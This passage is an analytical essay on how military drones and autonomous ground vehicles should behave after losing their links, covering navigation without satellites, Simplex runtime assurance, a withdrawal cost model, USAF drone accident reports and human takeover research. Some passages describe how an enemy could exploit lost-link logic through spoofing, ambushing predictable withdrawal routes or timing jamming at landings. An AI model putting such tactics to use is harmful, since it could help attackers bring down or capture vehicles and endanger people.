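Both studies support plans that involve few sudden manoeuvres and that everyone nearby knows in advance. They are less informative about war. Thompson and colleagues assumed that the pilot could still talk to the controllers and that the drone could land itself. The controllers rarely looked up the published routes because they could ask the pilot. A jammer may also block voice radio, and neither study included an enemy who would benefit from knowing the route.

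### Finding the way back without satellites

Drones typically return to base after losing their link, because they can pick up a direct radio signal again there. But in the invented case at the junction, the enemy has also jammed satellite navigation. At the 2 per cent drift rate given earlier, travelling five kilometres out and five back could leave the vehicle 200 metres from where it should be. Retreating 1.6 kilometres to the last point of contact would add only about 32 metres to the error, which is another reason to prefer it to returning to base.

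Spoofing can be worse than jamming. If a false signal shifts the reported position one kilometre east, a vehicle returning to base will stop one kilometre west of it, where the reported position matches the base's coordinates. An enemy who knows where the base is could use this to steer the vehicle into a trap.

A vehicle can also use cameras to track its movement. In this method, called visual odometry, software picks out details such as the corner of a wall, finds them again in the next image, and calculates how the vehicle must have moved. Errors still add up, but often more slowly than when the vehicle measures distance by its tracks, which can slip in mud. The software can stop the errors from growing by matching the camera images against stored aerial photographs to find the vehicle's position on the map. Aircraft can also find their position by comparing the height of the ground below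 with a stored terrain map.

A ground vehicle can also record images on the way out and use them to retrace its path. It only has to detect whether it is to the left or right of that path, so it doesn't need its exact position. A forward-facing camera views the route from the opposite direction on the way back, so the vehicle needs a rear camera or has to reverse.

These methods depend on the surroundings looking familiar. Smoke, fresh snow or darkness can hide the details, open water has hardly any, and shelling may have destroyed the buildings in the photograph. The software may also match the wrong place, since one farm junction can look much like another. Comparing the match with visual odometry would expose a jump of 300 metres in a second, but not a small error. The vehicle therefore needs a plan for when it can't find its way, which for a ground vehicle is usually to stop.

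### An untrusted driver and a simple backup

Engineers can trust the fallback without trusting the software that normally drives the vehicle. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller drives while a runtime monitor checks for danger. If the monitor detects any, a switch transfers control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. The general method is called runtime assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name Simplex to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the motto "using simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 paper by Sha.

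*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM, offers the method as an alternative to proving complex software safe before flight. One of its examples is the system that keeps American F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over, pulls the aircraft clear, and then returns control to the pilot.

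The backup can be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. For the reconnaissance vehicle, it might just brake and stay put. A second copy of the main controller would be a poor backup because it would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this weakness as a reason for using a different kind of algorithm.

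The vehicle must switch to the backup early enough, because the backup can only recover from some states. Suppose the vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second towards a ditch, and the backup can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is v²/2a, or 12.5 metres. If the monitor and the switch take half a second to act, the vehicle covers another 5 metres, so the switch to the backup must begin at least 17.5 metres from the ditch. On mud that halves the braking, this distance grows to 30 metres, so a limit of 20 metres that works on a dry road would be too short.

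ASTM therefore asks designers to set two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safety, and the system has failed if the vehicle crosses it. The inner limit triggers the backup. It must leave enough room for detection, switching and recovery, but it should not be so far inside the outer limit that the backup keeps taking over unnecessarily.

Recent work tries to make the inner limit no stricter than necessary. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can bring a machine back to a stable condition. The more closely the region certified for the backup matches the real one, the more freedom the main controller has. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that constructs this region during operation to suit the current context,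 and can switch between several backups. The system remained safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. For the vehicle near the ditch, this would mean a limit of 17.5 metres on a dry road and 30 on mud, provided that the software can detect which surface the vehicle is on.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the arrangement on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, each with a neural network as the untrusted controller. They isolated the backup and the monitor from the network on the same chip, so that a crash or cyberattack on one side would not spread to the other. For the pendulum, they could calculate the range of states from which the backup would recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The backup handled the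 networks' unsafe behaviour in both machines, and the rover test showed that a simple rule can prevent a collision. However, the study left out-of-distribution detection for future work, so it did not show whether the system could recognise a misleading scene.

ASTM also gives a formula for where the protection applies. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each backup demonstrably works, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor demonstrably detects trouble. The coverage is (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …), the conditions in which at least one backup and at least one monitor work. Designers must prevent use of the system outside this coverage. If the coverage has a gap, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, they must either fill it with a new monitor or backup or rule out operating there.

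The guarantee can cover some unanticipated situations, because a rule about braking distance works whether the obstacle is a tractor, a carrier or something the developers never imagined, as long as the sensors detect it. It doesn't cover mistakes about what the scene means, so a vehicle can stay a safe distance from a dozen farm workers and still report them as infantry.

Jamming can also block satellite navigation, leaving the vehicle unable to use it to return to base. The vehicle therefore needs several fallbacks in order of preference, such as using its recorded images to find its way back and, if that fails, stopping.

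Tsai and Hariri (2026) show in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* how much an ordinary monitor can miss. In a driving simulation, they gave vehicles faulty commands that caused no immediate danger but made the vehicles skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run short of fuel. They ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Share of missions completed | Share of faults detected |
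|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.44 | 0 |
| Ordinary Simplex | 0.44 | 0 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Monitor that predicts the rest of the mission | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The monitor in the third row detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission. The predictive monitor did better because it rejected bad commands before the vehicle carried them out. However, Tsai and Hariri designed it for the same types of fault they introduced, so it would probably do worse on a type nobody had thought of. Their result also applies to withdrawal, since a vehicle can drive home without hitting anything and still pass through a village it was supposed to avoid.

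### Putting numbers on withdrawal

Suppose an armed vehicle has permission to fire without approval, has lost its link, and raises an alarm that the scene is unfamiliar. Whether it should withdraw depends on six quantities:

- q is the chance that the situation is truly novel.
- h is the chance of wrongful harm if it is novel and the vehicle continues.
- L is the cost of that harm.
- M is the value of the mission that the vehicle gives up by leaving.
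- c is the chance of losing the vehicle while it withdraws.
- V is the value of the vehicle.

The vehicle should withdraw if the expected loss from continuing, q·h·L, is greater than the expected loss from withdrawing, M + c·V. The numbers that follow are invented. If h is 0.2, L is 1,000, M is 5, c is 0.1 and V is 20, the expected loss from withdrawing is 7.

| Case | Cost of continuing | Cost of withdrawing | Better choice |
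|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.045 | 9 | 7 | Withdraw |
| q = 0.005 | 1 | 7 | Continue |
| q = 0.71 | 142 | 7 | Withdraw |
| q = 0.045, but h = 0.02 | 0.9 | 7 | Continue |

In the earlier example, q, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.045 for the good detector, which wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary hours, and 0.005 for the poor one, which wrongly flags 20 per cent. Withdrawal is the better choice when q is above 0.035, so an alarm in the same place can justify withdrawal if it comes from the good detector but not if it comes from the poor one. Near an active enemy, q rises to 0.71 for the good detector, and the case for withdrawal is very strong.

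The totals over 100,000 hours lead to the same conclusion. The good detector raises 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are real. Withdrawing at every alarm costs about 14,650 and prevents harm worth 19,000. The poor detector raises 20,075 alarms, so withdrawing every time costs about 140,500 to prevent the same harm.

The case in the last row of the table is closer to that of the reconnaissance vehicle at the junction, which can't fire without its operator's approval. That vehicle could still run someone over or send a false report, but it can do much less harm alone. The argument for making a machine withdraw is therefore weaker when it can't fire on its own.

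The formula has at least two weaknesses. One is that it compares only two options, and stopping might be better than both. If the armed vehicle locked its gun and waited under cover, it might lose only 3 in mission value and reduce h to 0.01, with the same 10 per cent risk to the vehicle. The total would be 0.45 + 3 + 2, or 5.45, which is less than the total for withdrawing.

It also assigns a value to wrongful deaths so that they can be compared with equipment. Anyone who rejects that comparison can add a firm limit, for instance that the vehicle must never continue if q·h is above 1 in 2,000. With the poor detector, q·h is 1 in 1,000, so the vehicle would have to withdraw at every alarm, or about once every five hours. A commander who wants a limit this strict needs a better detector or a vehicle that can do less harm.

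### Is withdrawal the safe default?

People who design civilian robots can usually assume that stopping or going home does little harm. In war, that assumption fails in several ways.

Withdrawal can expose the vehicle. Turning round on an open road raises dust and shows a hot engine, which makes the vehicle easier to find than if it stood still in a ditch. The vehicle may also lead the enemy to its operator. If it approaches its own lines without a working radio, nervous soldiers there may shoot at it.

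Withdrawal can also mean abandoning people. A vehicle may be carrying a wounded soldier, clearing mines ahead of a column or relaying messages for others, who would lose their own link if it left. The formula should include this risk. If withdrawing creates a 5 per cent chance of a loss also counted as 1,000, it adds 50 to the 7 on the withdrawal side, and withdrawal is no longer the better choice. Stopping doesn't help the wounded soldier either, because he or she still has to reach a hospital.

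Finally, an enemy can learn to predict withdrawal. If jamming always sends the vehicle home by the same road, the enemy can mine that road and then switch on the jammer. Suppose an ambush destroys the vehicle 90 per cent of the time, and the risk on any other road is 10 per cent. With only one way home, the chance of losing the vehicle on the way back (c) rises to 0.9, and the expected loss from withdrawal is 23, compared with 9 for continuing. If the vehicle picks at random from four roads and the enemy can cover only one, c is 0.3 and the expected loss from withdrawal is 11. Few places have ten roads, but with that many, c falls to 0.18 and the expected loss to 8.6, which makes withdrawal slightly the better choice again.

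Controllers in the air traffic studies wanted to know the route in advance. An army can meet that need without making the route predictable to the enemy by choosing a different route for each mission and telling only its own side. Each vehicle should carry only its own plan, so that capturing one doesn't reveal the other vehicles' plans.

Even if vehicles vary their routes, the enemy can still use a jammer to drive them away, so some object that automatic withdrawal would give the enemy a sanctuary. Congestion can also still occur when one jammer cuts off a whole group. In the FAA study, controllers ranked two drones losing their links at about the same time as the second most difficult case, and a jammer could affect dozens.

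Withdrawal is therefore a good default only when the task can wait, nobody depends on the vehicle, and the way back is short and hard for an enemy to predict. Many reconnaissance missions meet these conditions, but escort and rescue missions usually do not. The commander knows which kind of mission it is before the vehicle leaves, so the default should be set in each mission's orders rather than at the factory.

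## What has happened when military drones lost contact?

The US Air Force has lost several drones after a link failed, and it has published its investigations of the crashes. In some cases, the drone's stored plan was working until a returning signal or a person on the ground interrupted it.

Most of these aircraft were Predators or Reapers, the Predator's larger successor. Each has a crew of two on the ground, a pilot and a sensor operator who runs the cameras. A crew near the runway handles take-off and landing by direct radio. After take-off, it hands the aircraft over to a mission crew, often in Nevada, which flies it by satellite. The air force calls the stored plan for a lost link an emergency mission, and the pilot has to update it as the aircraft moves.

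### A Predator flown blind, March 2016

On 8 March 2016, a Predator was climbing towards its working area in the US Central Command region, which centres on the Middle East. Its pilot, who was in Nevada, had 74 hours of experience with Predators. The sequence of events below comes from the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) on the crash.

| Time (GMT) | The aircraft | The crew |
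|---|---|---|
| 14:54 | Loses both links | The pilot's workstation freezes as he tries to update the emergency mission |
| 15:06 | Is flying south on its emergency mission; both links work for five to seven seconds | Moves the pilot's controls to the second workstation and sees that the aircraft is on its way home |
| Shortly after | Regains the command link only, turns back north-west and descends | Believes that both links are down and the emergency mission continues |
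| 15:14 | Drops below radar coverage | Still believes this |
| About 15:21 | Probably hits the ground | Still believes this |

The Predator began to descend when its crew moved the pilot's controls to the sensor operator's station. The two workstations are interchangeable, but the lever that sets the throttle on the pilot's station zooms the camera on the sensor operator's. The sensor operator's lever was all the way back, so the move set the engine to idle. The autopilot was holding a fixed airspeed, which the aircraft could maintain at idle only by losing height.

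None of this would have mattered if the command link had stayed down. At about the time the links dropped again, the wing's operations centre phoned to say that the satellite station had muted the signal. Muting cuts the command link and so forces the aircraft into its emergency mission. An instructor in the control station asked the satellite station to restore the signal, which was a natural request, but the muting was keeping the aircraft on its way home.

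The crew could not see the change because, when the return link is dead, the screen looks the same whether or not the command link works. The board president named this, the idle throttle and the airspeed hold together as the cause. Air traffic radar still covered the aircraft for about eight minutes after the workstation switch, so asking the controllers for its heading and height could have revealed the mistake.

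The crew had one checklist for a lost link and another for a frozen workstation, but neither covered both at once. They started with the lost-link checklist, whose first step was to disable the command link, which they could not do from a frozen workstation. The frozen-workstation checklist did not include muting the signal or matching the levers before switching. More experienced pilots knew to mute the signal first and then either reset the workstation or move to a spare control station. The board considered this clearly better than the official procedure, although it broke the rules.

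The pilot and the instructor were also confused about who was in command. The instructor had joined the flight unannounced, and the pilot, who had just finished his training, expected to be tested. Once the emergency began, the pilot thought the instructor had taken responsibility for saving the aircraft, while the instructor thought he was there to observe and that the pilot was in full control.

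The board was less convincing about why the return link failed. The manufacturer said the second workstation held the wrong encryption keys. The board did not consider this a significant factor, partly because crews lost the return link so often. But if the return link often fails while the command link still works, crews will often be able to send commands without receiving data from the aircraft, and the control station needs to warn them when this happens.

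### A Reaper on the runway, August 2023

According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a Reaper drone landed normally at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 and was wrecked 33 seconds later.

| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The wheels touch, and the pilot moves the throttle lever to idle |
| 3 | The aircraft loses the command link and goes to full power |
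| 12 | It lifts off again |
| 18 | The command link returns, and the engine drops to idle to match the pilot's lever |
| 22 | The aircraft reaches its highest point and stalls, meaning that the wings no longer produce enough lift |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and raises the nose steeply, which deepens the stall |
| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

The software behind the second take-off is called high-speed lost-link logic. If the link fails during take-off or landing, it makes the aircraft climb away from the ground and anyone nearby, try to regain contact, and if necessary fly to a recovery location. This logic worked correctly. The problem came from another rule, which ends all lost-link behaviour as soon as the command link returns. If the pilot was flying by hand when the link failed, the aircraft immediately starts following the pilot's levers again, whatever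 position they are in.

The crew noticed that the aircraft was going around for another attempt, but didn't realize this was because it had lost the link. A loud beep and a red warning had announced the loss, and the camera had switched from daylight to infrared. Reaper crews have two standard responses: pushing the throttle lever to full to match what the aircraft is doing, or switching off the ground antenna so that the link can't return. Switching off the antenna could have saved the aircraft, and the cockpit transcript shows that the pilot knew of this option.

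The pilot had planned an automatic landing but took manual control because the aircraft was too high on its approach. This decision probably mattered a great deal, because if the link had failed during an automatic landing, restoring it would not have returned throttle control to the lever.

The board blamed the loss of the link, the pilot's failure to carry out the go-around procedure, and the sensor operator's failure to check the throttle and pitch settings. It said the crew should have been ready because they had dealt with link problems every day of their deployment. But daily problems can also make a crew less ready, because people get used to warnings that usually turn out not to matter. The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper, so inexperience explains little. The crew also had only 15 seconds between the loss of the link and its return. The board did not list the rule that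 left an airborne aircraft with its throttle at idle among the causes or contributing factors.

The link was in poor condition. A cable to one of the aircraft's antennas was close to failing completely, although mechanics had replaced it ten days earlier, and the crew had to use an antenna arrangement that was worse for landing. The ground antenna was misaligned and its fibre-optic connection had deteriorated. The manufacturer, General Atomics, could not work out why the link came back.

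On 13 June 2021, another Reaper lost its link while accelerating for take-off from a base in Central Command's region and did not regain it, according to AFSOC, the air force's special operations command. The aircraft was pulling to the left, and the pilot was steering it back towards the centre line when the return link failed. The aircraft also stopped detecting the command link. Above 50 knots the software continues a take-off without the pilot, so the take-off continued, but nothing corrected the pull to the left. The aircraft ran off the runway, hit a sign and caught fire, at a cost of about $18 million.

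The software's designers had good reason to make the aircraft continue, since at high speed it may not have enough runway left to stop. They had evidently not planned for an aircraft that needed constant steering to go straight. The interference came from another American aircraft, which a crew had switched on too close to the ground antenna.

### Two crews and one Global Hawk, August 2021

On 6 August 2021, a Global Hawk crashed in a field in North Dakota 71 minutes after a workstation froze. It was the most expensive of these accidents and took the longest to unfold.

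The RQ-4 had been flying for nearly 14 hours when the mission pilot's workstation stopped responding at about 06:16 local time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*. The pilot had asked the aircraft for several detailed status reports within a minute, and according to the log, the workstation froze at the same time, but the board did not definitively identify the cause. No written procedure covered making so many requests so quickly.

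The aircraft turned for Grand Forks Air Force Base on its stored route, which included a descent and an automatic landing. It was at 54,000 feet when the workstation froze, according to the press report *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance*, and it did not descend because the frozen workstation was still connected. The procedure was for the pilot to cut the connection promptly, after which the aircraft would have landed by itself. The pilot waited too long, so the aircraft arrived too high to land and began its stored missed-approach route, a circuit that leads back to another attempt.

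The mission pilot then cut the connection, and a pilot and an instructor who normally handled take-offs and landings took over from a different control station. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the second pilot was slow to set up the workstation and then ordered a change of altitude when the aircraft needed a new route. The aircraft kept to the missed-approach route but flew it about 4,000 feet too high.

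Neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed that the aircraft was too high. They also did not know that they had to give it a new route once it passed the start of the final approach for the second time. It therefore began to land from 4,000 feet too high and could not descend in time. It flew over the base and hit the ground 6.8 miles north of the runway, still under control and with its engine and link working.

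The board attributed the crash to the second pilot's choice of command and the instructor's failure to step in. It counted the late disconnection and the frozen workstation as significant contributing factors. CHIRP's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)*, a commentary from a British aviation and maritime safety charity, puts more emphasis on the pilots' failure to understand the control logic, which left them reacting late to the aircraft from early on and unable to catch up. CHIRP adds that a pilot on board would have been less likely to miss the error in height.

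CHIRP's explanation covers more of the sequence of events. A crew that knew the missed-approach logic would have seen why changing altitude was dangerous, and a mission pilot who understood the stored route would have had an obvious reason to disconnect. Both explanations are reasons to improve training, but CHIRP's also raises the question of how much of the logic a crew can be expected to remember in an emergency.

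### Two Predators that did not come home, 2017

In two further accidents nobody interrupted the emergency mission, and the aircraft still did not return.

On 21 August 2017, a Predator in Central Command's region lost its link at 13,000 feet. While the crew worked on the problem, radar controllers told them that the aircraft had crashed. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found no evidence that the aircraft had tried to fly its emergency mission. Investigators recovered the wreck and traced the failure to the primary control module, an essential part of the flight controls. Mechanics had installed the module six days earlier to replace one that had malfunctioned.

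In this case, one failed part cut the connection and also left the drone unable to fly its emergency mission. The rover in the Simplex experiments had an isolated backup to address the same weakness, since a fallback can't help if it depends on the component that failed.

Two weeks later, on 4 September, the same wing lost another Predator at the same altitude. The aircraft had been flying for about 16 hours, and a new crew had sat down at the controls less than a minute before. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the crew ran the checklist and asked radar stations and a nearby fighter to look for the aircraft. Neither found any certain trace of it near its last position or along its emergency route, and nobody has reported finding the wreck. The sky was clear, and both crew members had about 2,000 hours on the Predator.

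The board gave the cause as a lost link that the crew could not re-establish "for unknown reasons", but did not explain why this happened. A second control module failure could explain the disappearance, but the evidence does not favour it. The control station's data logs had pointed to the module in August, whereas analysts found no malfunction in them in September.

The timing suggests that the crew change may have caused the link failure. If crews change every four hours, an unrelated failure has only a 1 in 240 chance of falling in the minute after a change. That is a reason to look closely at what happens during a handover, and maintenance staff inspected the control station but found no fault. The timing doesn't prove a connection, because a coincidence this unlikely will eventually occur among hundreds of link failures.

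A Global Hawk had crashed earlier, on 20 August 2011, after losing all its links several hours into a mission to relay communications over Afghanistan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*, the controller followed the correct procedures, and investigators could not determine a clear cause in that case either.

### Strays, a capture and drones pushed off course

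On 2 August 2010, a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to its airfield, but it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control through another ground station and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault.

In September 2009, a US Air Force Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding and stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The air force sent a crewed aircraft to shoot it down over a remote area in the north. This backup works only if a fighter is close enough and the drone is slow enough to catch.

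In December 2011, Iran put on display an RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone. According to Iranian accounts, an electronic attack jammed the drone's links and then fed it false satellite navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if at its own base. American officials blamed a malfunction. Each explanation suits the side that gave it. The Iranian account is technically possible, since spoofing can lead a returning aircraft to the wrong place, but nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence what happened.

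The war in Ukraine has produced similar disputes. In August 2025 a drone came down in a field in Estonia. The Estonian security service suspected that it was a Ukrainian drone aimed at a target in Russia and that Russian jamming had pushed it off course. The following month about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus said that jamming had led some of them astray, while the Polish government called the intrusion deliberate. A stray drone is hard to distinguish from one sent deliberately, at least until someone examines its stored route.

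An uncrewed boat controlled only by satellite can also lose contact without being jammed, if it leaves the network's coverage area. In 2022, according to Elon Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Ukrainian attack drones approaching the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their connection to the Starlink satellite network and washed ashore. Starlink had no active coverage there.

### Why contact can be more dangerous than silence

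In the crashes of March 2016, August 2021 and August 2023, the command link was working when the aircraft hit the ground, even though each accident began with a loss of control. This suggests that designers should give as much thought to how a stored plan ends as to how it starts.

One remedy is to require a minute of steady contact and a new order before the drone resumes its task. The table applies this rule to the six accidents with the fullest accounts. The judgements in the last column are estimates, since nobody has tested the rule on these aircraft.

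| Accident | Command link at the crash | Would the rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, March 2016 | Working, unknown to the crew | Probably: the crew gave no new order, so the emergency mission would have continued |
| Reaper, August 2023 | Working | Probably: the aircraft would have kept climbing at full power |
| Global Hawk, August 2021 | Working, through the second crew | No: the crew gave a new order, and it was the wrong one |
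| Reaper, June 2021 | Lost | No |
| Predator, August 2017 | Lost | No: the part needed for flight had failed |
| Predator, September 2017 | Lost | Unknown |

The rule is a drawback when the software is doing the wrong thing, as on the runway in June 2021, because the operator then needs control back immediately, not a minute later. Designers could add a button that lets the operator take over early, as long as the screen first shows the difference between what the aircraft is doing and what the controls would make it do. At Kanoya, the screen would have shown full power against idle. The button doesn't help without a return link, so in the Predator's case the aircraft should have continued its emergency mission.

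The Global Hawk is an exception, because its stored plan would have worked if the mission pilot had promptly cut the connection. But people who see an aircraft in trouble want to restore contact, and the instructor in the Predator's control station did so. Crews therefore need to know when to leave an aircraft alone, which is hard to practise and goes against much of what pilots learn.

Crews were confused about who was in control in three different ways. The Predator's pilot and instructor each thought the other was in charge. At Kanoya, the crew did not realise that the software was flying the aircraft. The Global Hawk was handed from a crew in one control station to a crew in another, and the second crew did not understand the aircraft's stored logic. A rule about who commands would have resolved the first confusion, but the other two require a display that shows which logic is running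 and what it will do next.

Some of the stored logic also did not fit the situation. The take-off software in the June 2021 case was designed for an aircraft that would run straight, and the Global Hawk's missed-approach route was designed for a normal height. At Kanoya, by contrast, the designers had written the logic for exactly the phase of flight in which it was used, and it failed only because a general rule for regaining the link did not allow for a pilot who had just landed. Testing each piece of logic separately would probably not reveal this fault, because it appears only when the link fails and returns within seconds.

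### What the accident record leaves out

Accident reports provide little evidence of how often lost-link plans fail, because a drone that loses contact and flies home usually produces no public report. Such cases must be common, since the crew at Kanoya had link problems daily and the board on the 2016 Predator described loss of the return link as frequent. Most of these link failures evidently ended without a crash.

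Because accident reports omit the times a procedure worked, they can make the safer of two procedures look more dangerous. Suppose that aircraft use procedure A 1,000 times and crash 5 times, and use procedure B 20 times and crash once. Someone who read only the accident reports might conclude that A is more dangerous, although aircraft crash 0.5 per cent of the time under A and 5 per cent under B. The published reports give the number of crashes but not the number of times a link failed, so nobody can calculate such rates from them.

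The boards' purpose may also influence what they find. They are instructed to preserve evidence for lawsuits, claims and disciplinary action as well as to establish the facts, which gives them reason to ask who broke a procedure. At Kanoya and Grand Forks they concentrated on the crews, but the board on the 2016 Predator put the missing indication first and severely criticised the checklists.

People were flying most of the drones in these reports from moment to moment, and several crashes depended on the position of a lever. The reconnaissance vehicle at the junction has no throttle lever, but an outdated order could cause a similar problem. If the operator's last order before the jamming was to drive on, and the software carries it out when the link returns, the vehicle will act on a decision the operator made before seeing the tractor.

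No board found that an enemy had jammed the aircraft, although the cause of the link failure in September 2017 remains undetermined. Jamming would make such accidents more likely, because an enemy can choose when the link fails and when it returns. At Kanoya the link was down for 15 seconds at the worst possible time. That timing is unlikely to occur by chance, but an enemy who had read the accident report and had a transmitter in range of the runway could try to reproduce it at every landing.

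## Does handing the decision to a human work?

A vehicle that can't assess a scene can hand the task to a person, which engineers call escalation. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists what a supervisor needs: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to step in, and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link.

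Jamming undermines all of these conditions. The operator needs the return link to know what is happening and the command link to intervene. A weak link that still passes some messages causes delays, because each message takes longer and the radio has to repeat some. A strict reading of "permanent" would rule out supervision wherever an enemy might jam the link.

The ICRC adds that supervisors must be able to predict what the machine will do, which requires a predictable environment. An unanticipated situation does not meet that condition, so the vehicle is hardest to supervise when it most depends on its operator.

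### The handover, step by step

Suppose the vehicle at the junction can see the tractor and the people behind it along 300 metres of road. At a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second, they will be out of sight after 250 seconds. The vehicle and its operator must complete six steps to get an answer in that time. The table gives invented times in seconds for each step, over a clear link with live video and over a heavily jammed link that carries only 10 bits per second.

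| Step | Clear link, video | Jammed link, text | Jammed link, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alarm | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The message reaches the operator | 1 | 40 | 4,000 |
| The operator understands the scene | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The operator decides | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The order reaches the vehicle | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The vehicle carries it out | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 130 | 173 | 4,133 |

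With video, the operator has two minutes to spare. A 50-character text also gets an answer in time, but a small photograph of 5,000 bytes takes more than an hour to arrive.

The text message is fast because it leaves out the picture, so the operator has to rely on the machine's description. A message that reads "armoured vehicle, 12 infantry, 97%" gives the operator no reason to suspect that the vehicle is a tractor. A better message lists the parts that the software detected, such as a tractor, a towed carrier, 12 people on foot and some long objects. The software may recognise each part correctly even when it mislabels the whole scene.

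The vehicle can measure the link's data rate to decide whether to send text or a photograph. In this example, a photograph arrives in time if the link carries more than about 330 bits per second. Below that rate, the vehicle should send text, and the operator should treat the answer as provisional. The operator can reasonably order the vehicle to wait or move back based on 50 characters of text, but should not order it to fire.

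The vehicle can also send its question through a relay, such as a drone outside the jammed area. In the earlier example, with the jammer one kilometre away, the noise was 100 times stronger than the orders. A relay with equal power three kilometres from the vehicle cuts that ratio to nine, which is low enough for a radio that can work through tenfold noise. The relay must also be far enough from the jammer to receive the vehicle's pictures.

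If nothing gets through, the vehicle can store its question and send it when contact returns. The answer will come too late for a decision about the people at the junction, but the exchange may let the operator correct a false report before a commander acts on it. Each question and answer should have a timestamp and an expiry time, so that the vehicle doesn't apply an answer about one scene to the next.

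A late answer matters more when the human is on the loop than in the loop, because the machine doesn't wait for approval. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that they always alert the operator, and leave enough time to respond, before an attack begins.

### How long people take to take over

The best measurements of takeover time come from research on cars. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 drivers in a motorway simulator and asked them to take back control when there was no emergency. Most did so within several seconds, and they were slower if they had been reading. The slowest took about 26 seconds. Planning for the average driver would therefore leave some drivers far too little time.

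A military operator would probably take longer than these drivers did. The drivers were sitting in the vehicle with the road in front of them, and the experiment measured when they took the controls, not when they understood the traffic. An operator who switches from one vehicle's screen to another's has to work out where the second vehicle is and what it has been doing.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes a sudden transfer of control from autopilot to pilot as a cause of many aviation accidents, and cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The ICRC also warns that an immediate takeover can be more dangerous than waiting, since an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its pilot works out what is happening.

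Long quiet periods make the problem worse. In 2004 an American general asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on army air defence systems, answers in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at this and that it is unrealistic for an army to expect them to do it reliably.

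### Too much trust and too little

An operator who takes over in time may still just agree with the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to report a few events. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of those events, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, most students followed the aid.

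Horowitz and Kahn tested how reliance on AI advice varies with people's knowledge of AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

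If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them better judges. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show what a course would do. The participants were also members of the public whose decisions had no real consequences.

Operators can also trust a machine too little, especially if it often raises false alarms. In 1988, the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Boulanin and colleagues count this as a case of too little trust.

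A more reliable machine can make its operator less careful. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1 case in 100 and an alert operator misses 10 per cent of its errors, so that 10 errors in 10,000 cases get through. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, but the operator relaxes and misses 41 per cent of its errors, about 4 in 10,000 cases get through. This is still an improvement, but only 1 would have got through if the operator had stayed alert.

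In unanticipated situations, however, the machine may be no better than before. If both versions are wrong in half of such situations, the share of uncorrected errors rises from 5 per cent to about 20 per cent. The vehicle would have a better overall record but be more dangerous at places like the junction.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Armies hope that one operator will be able to supervise several vehicles. Robotics researchers call the maximum number the fan-out. They estimate it by dividing the average time between a vehicle's requests for help by the time the operator spends on each request. If each vehicle needs help every 20 minutes on average and each request takes two minutes, the fan-out is ten vehicles.

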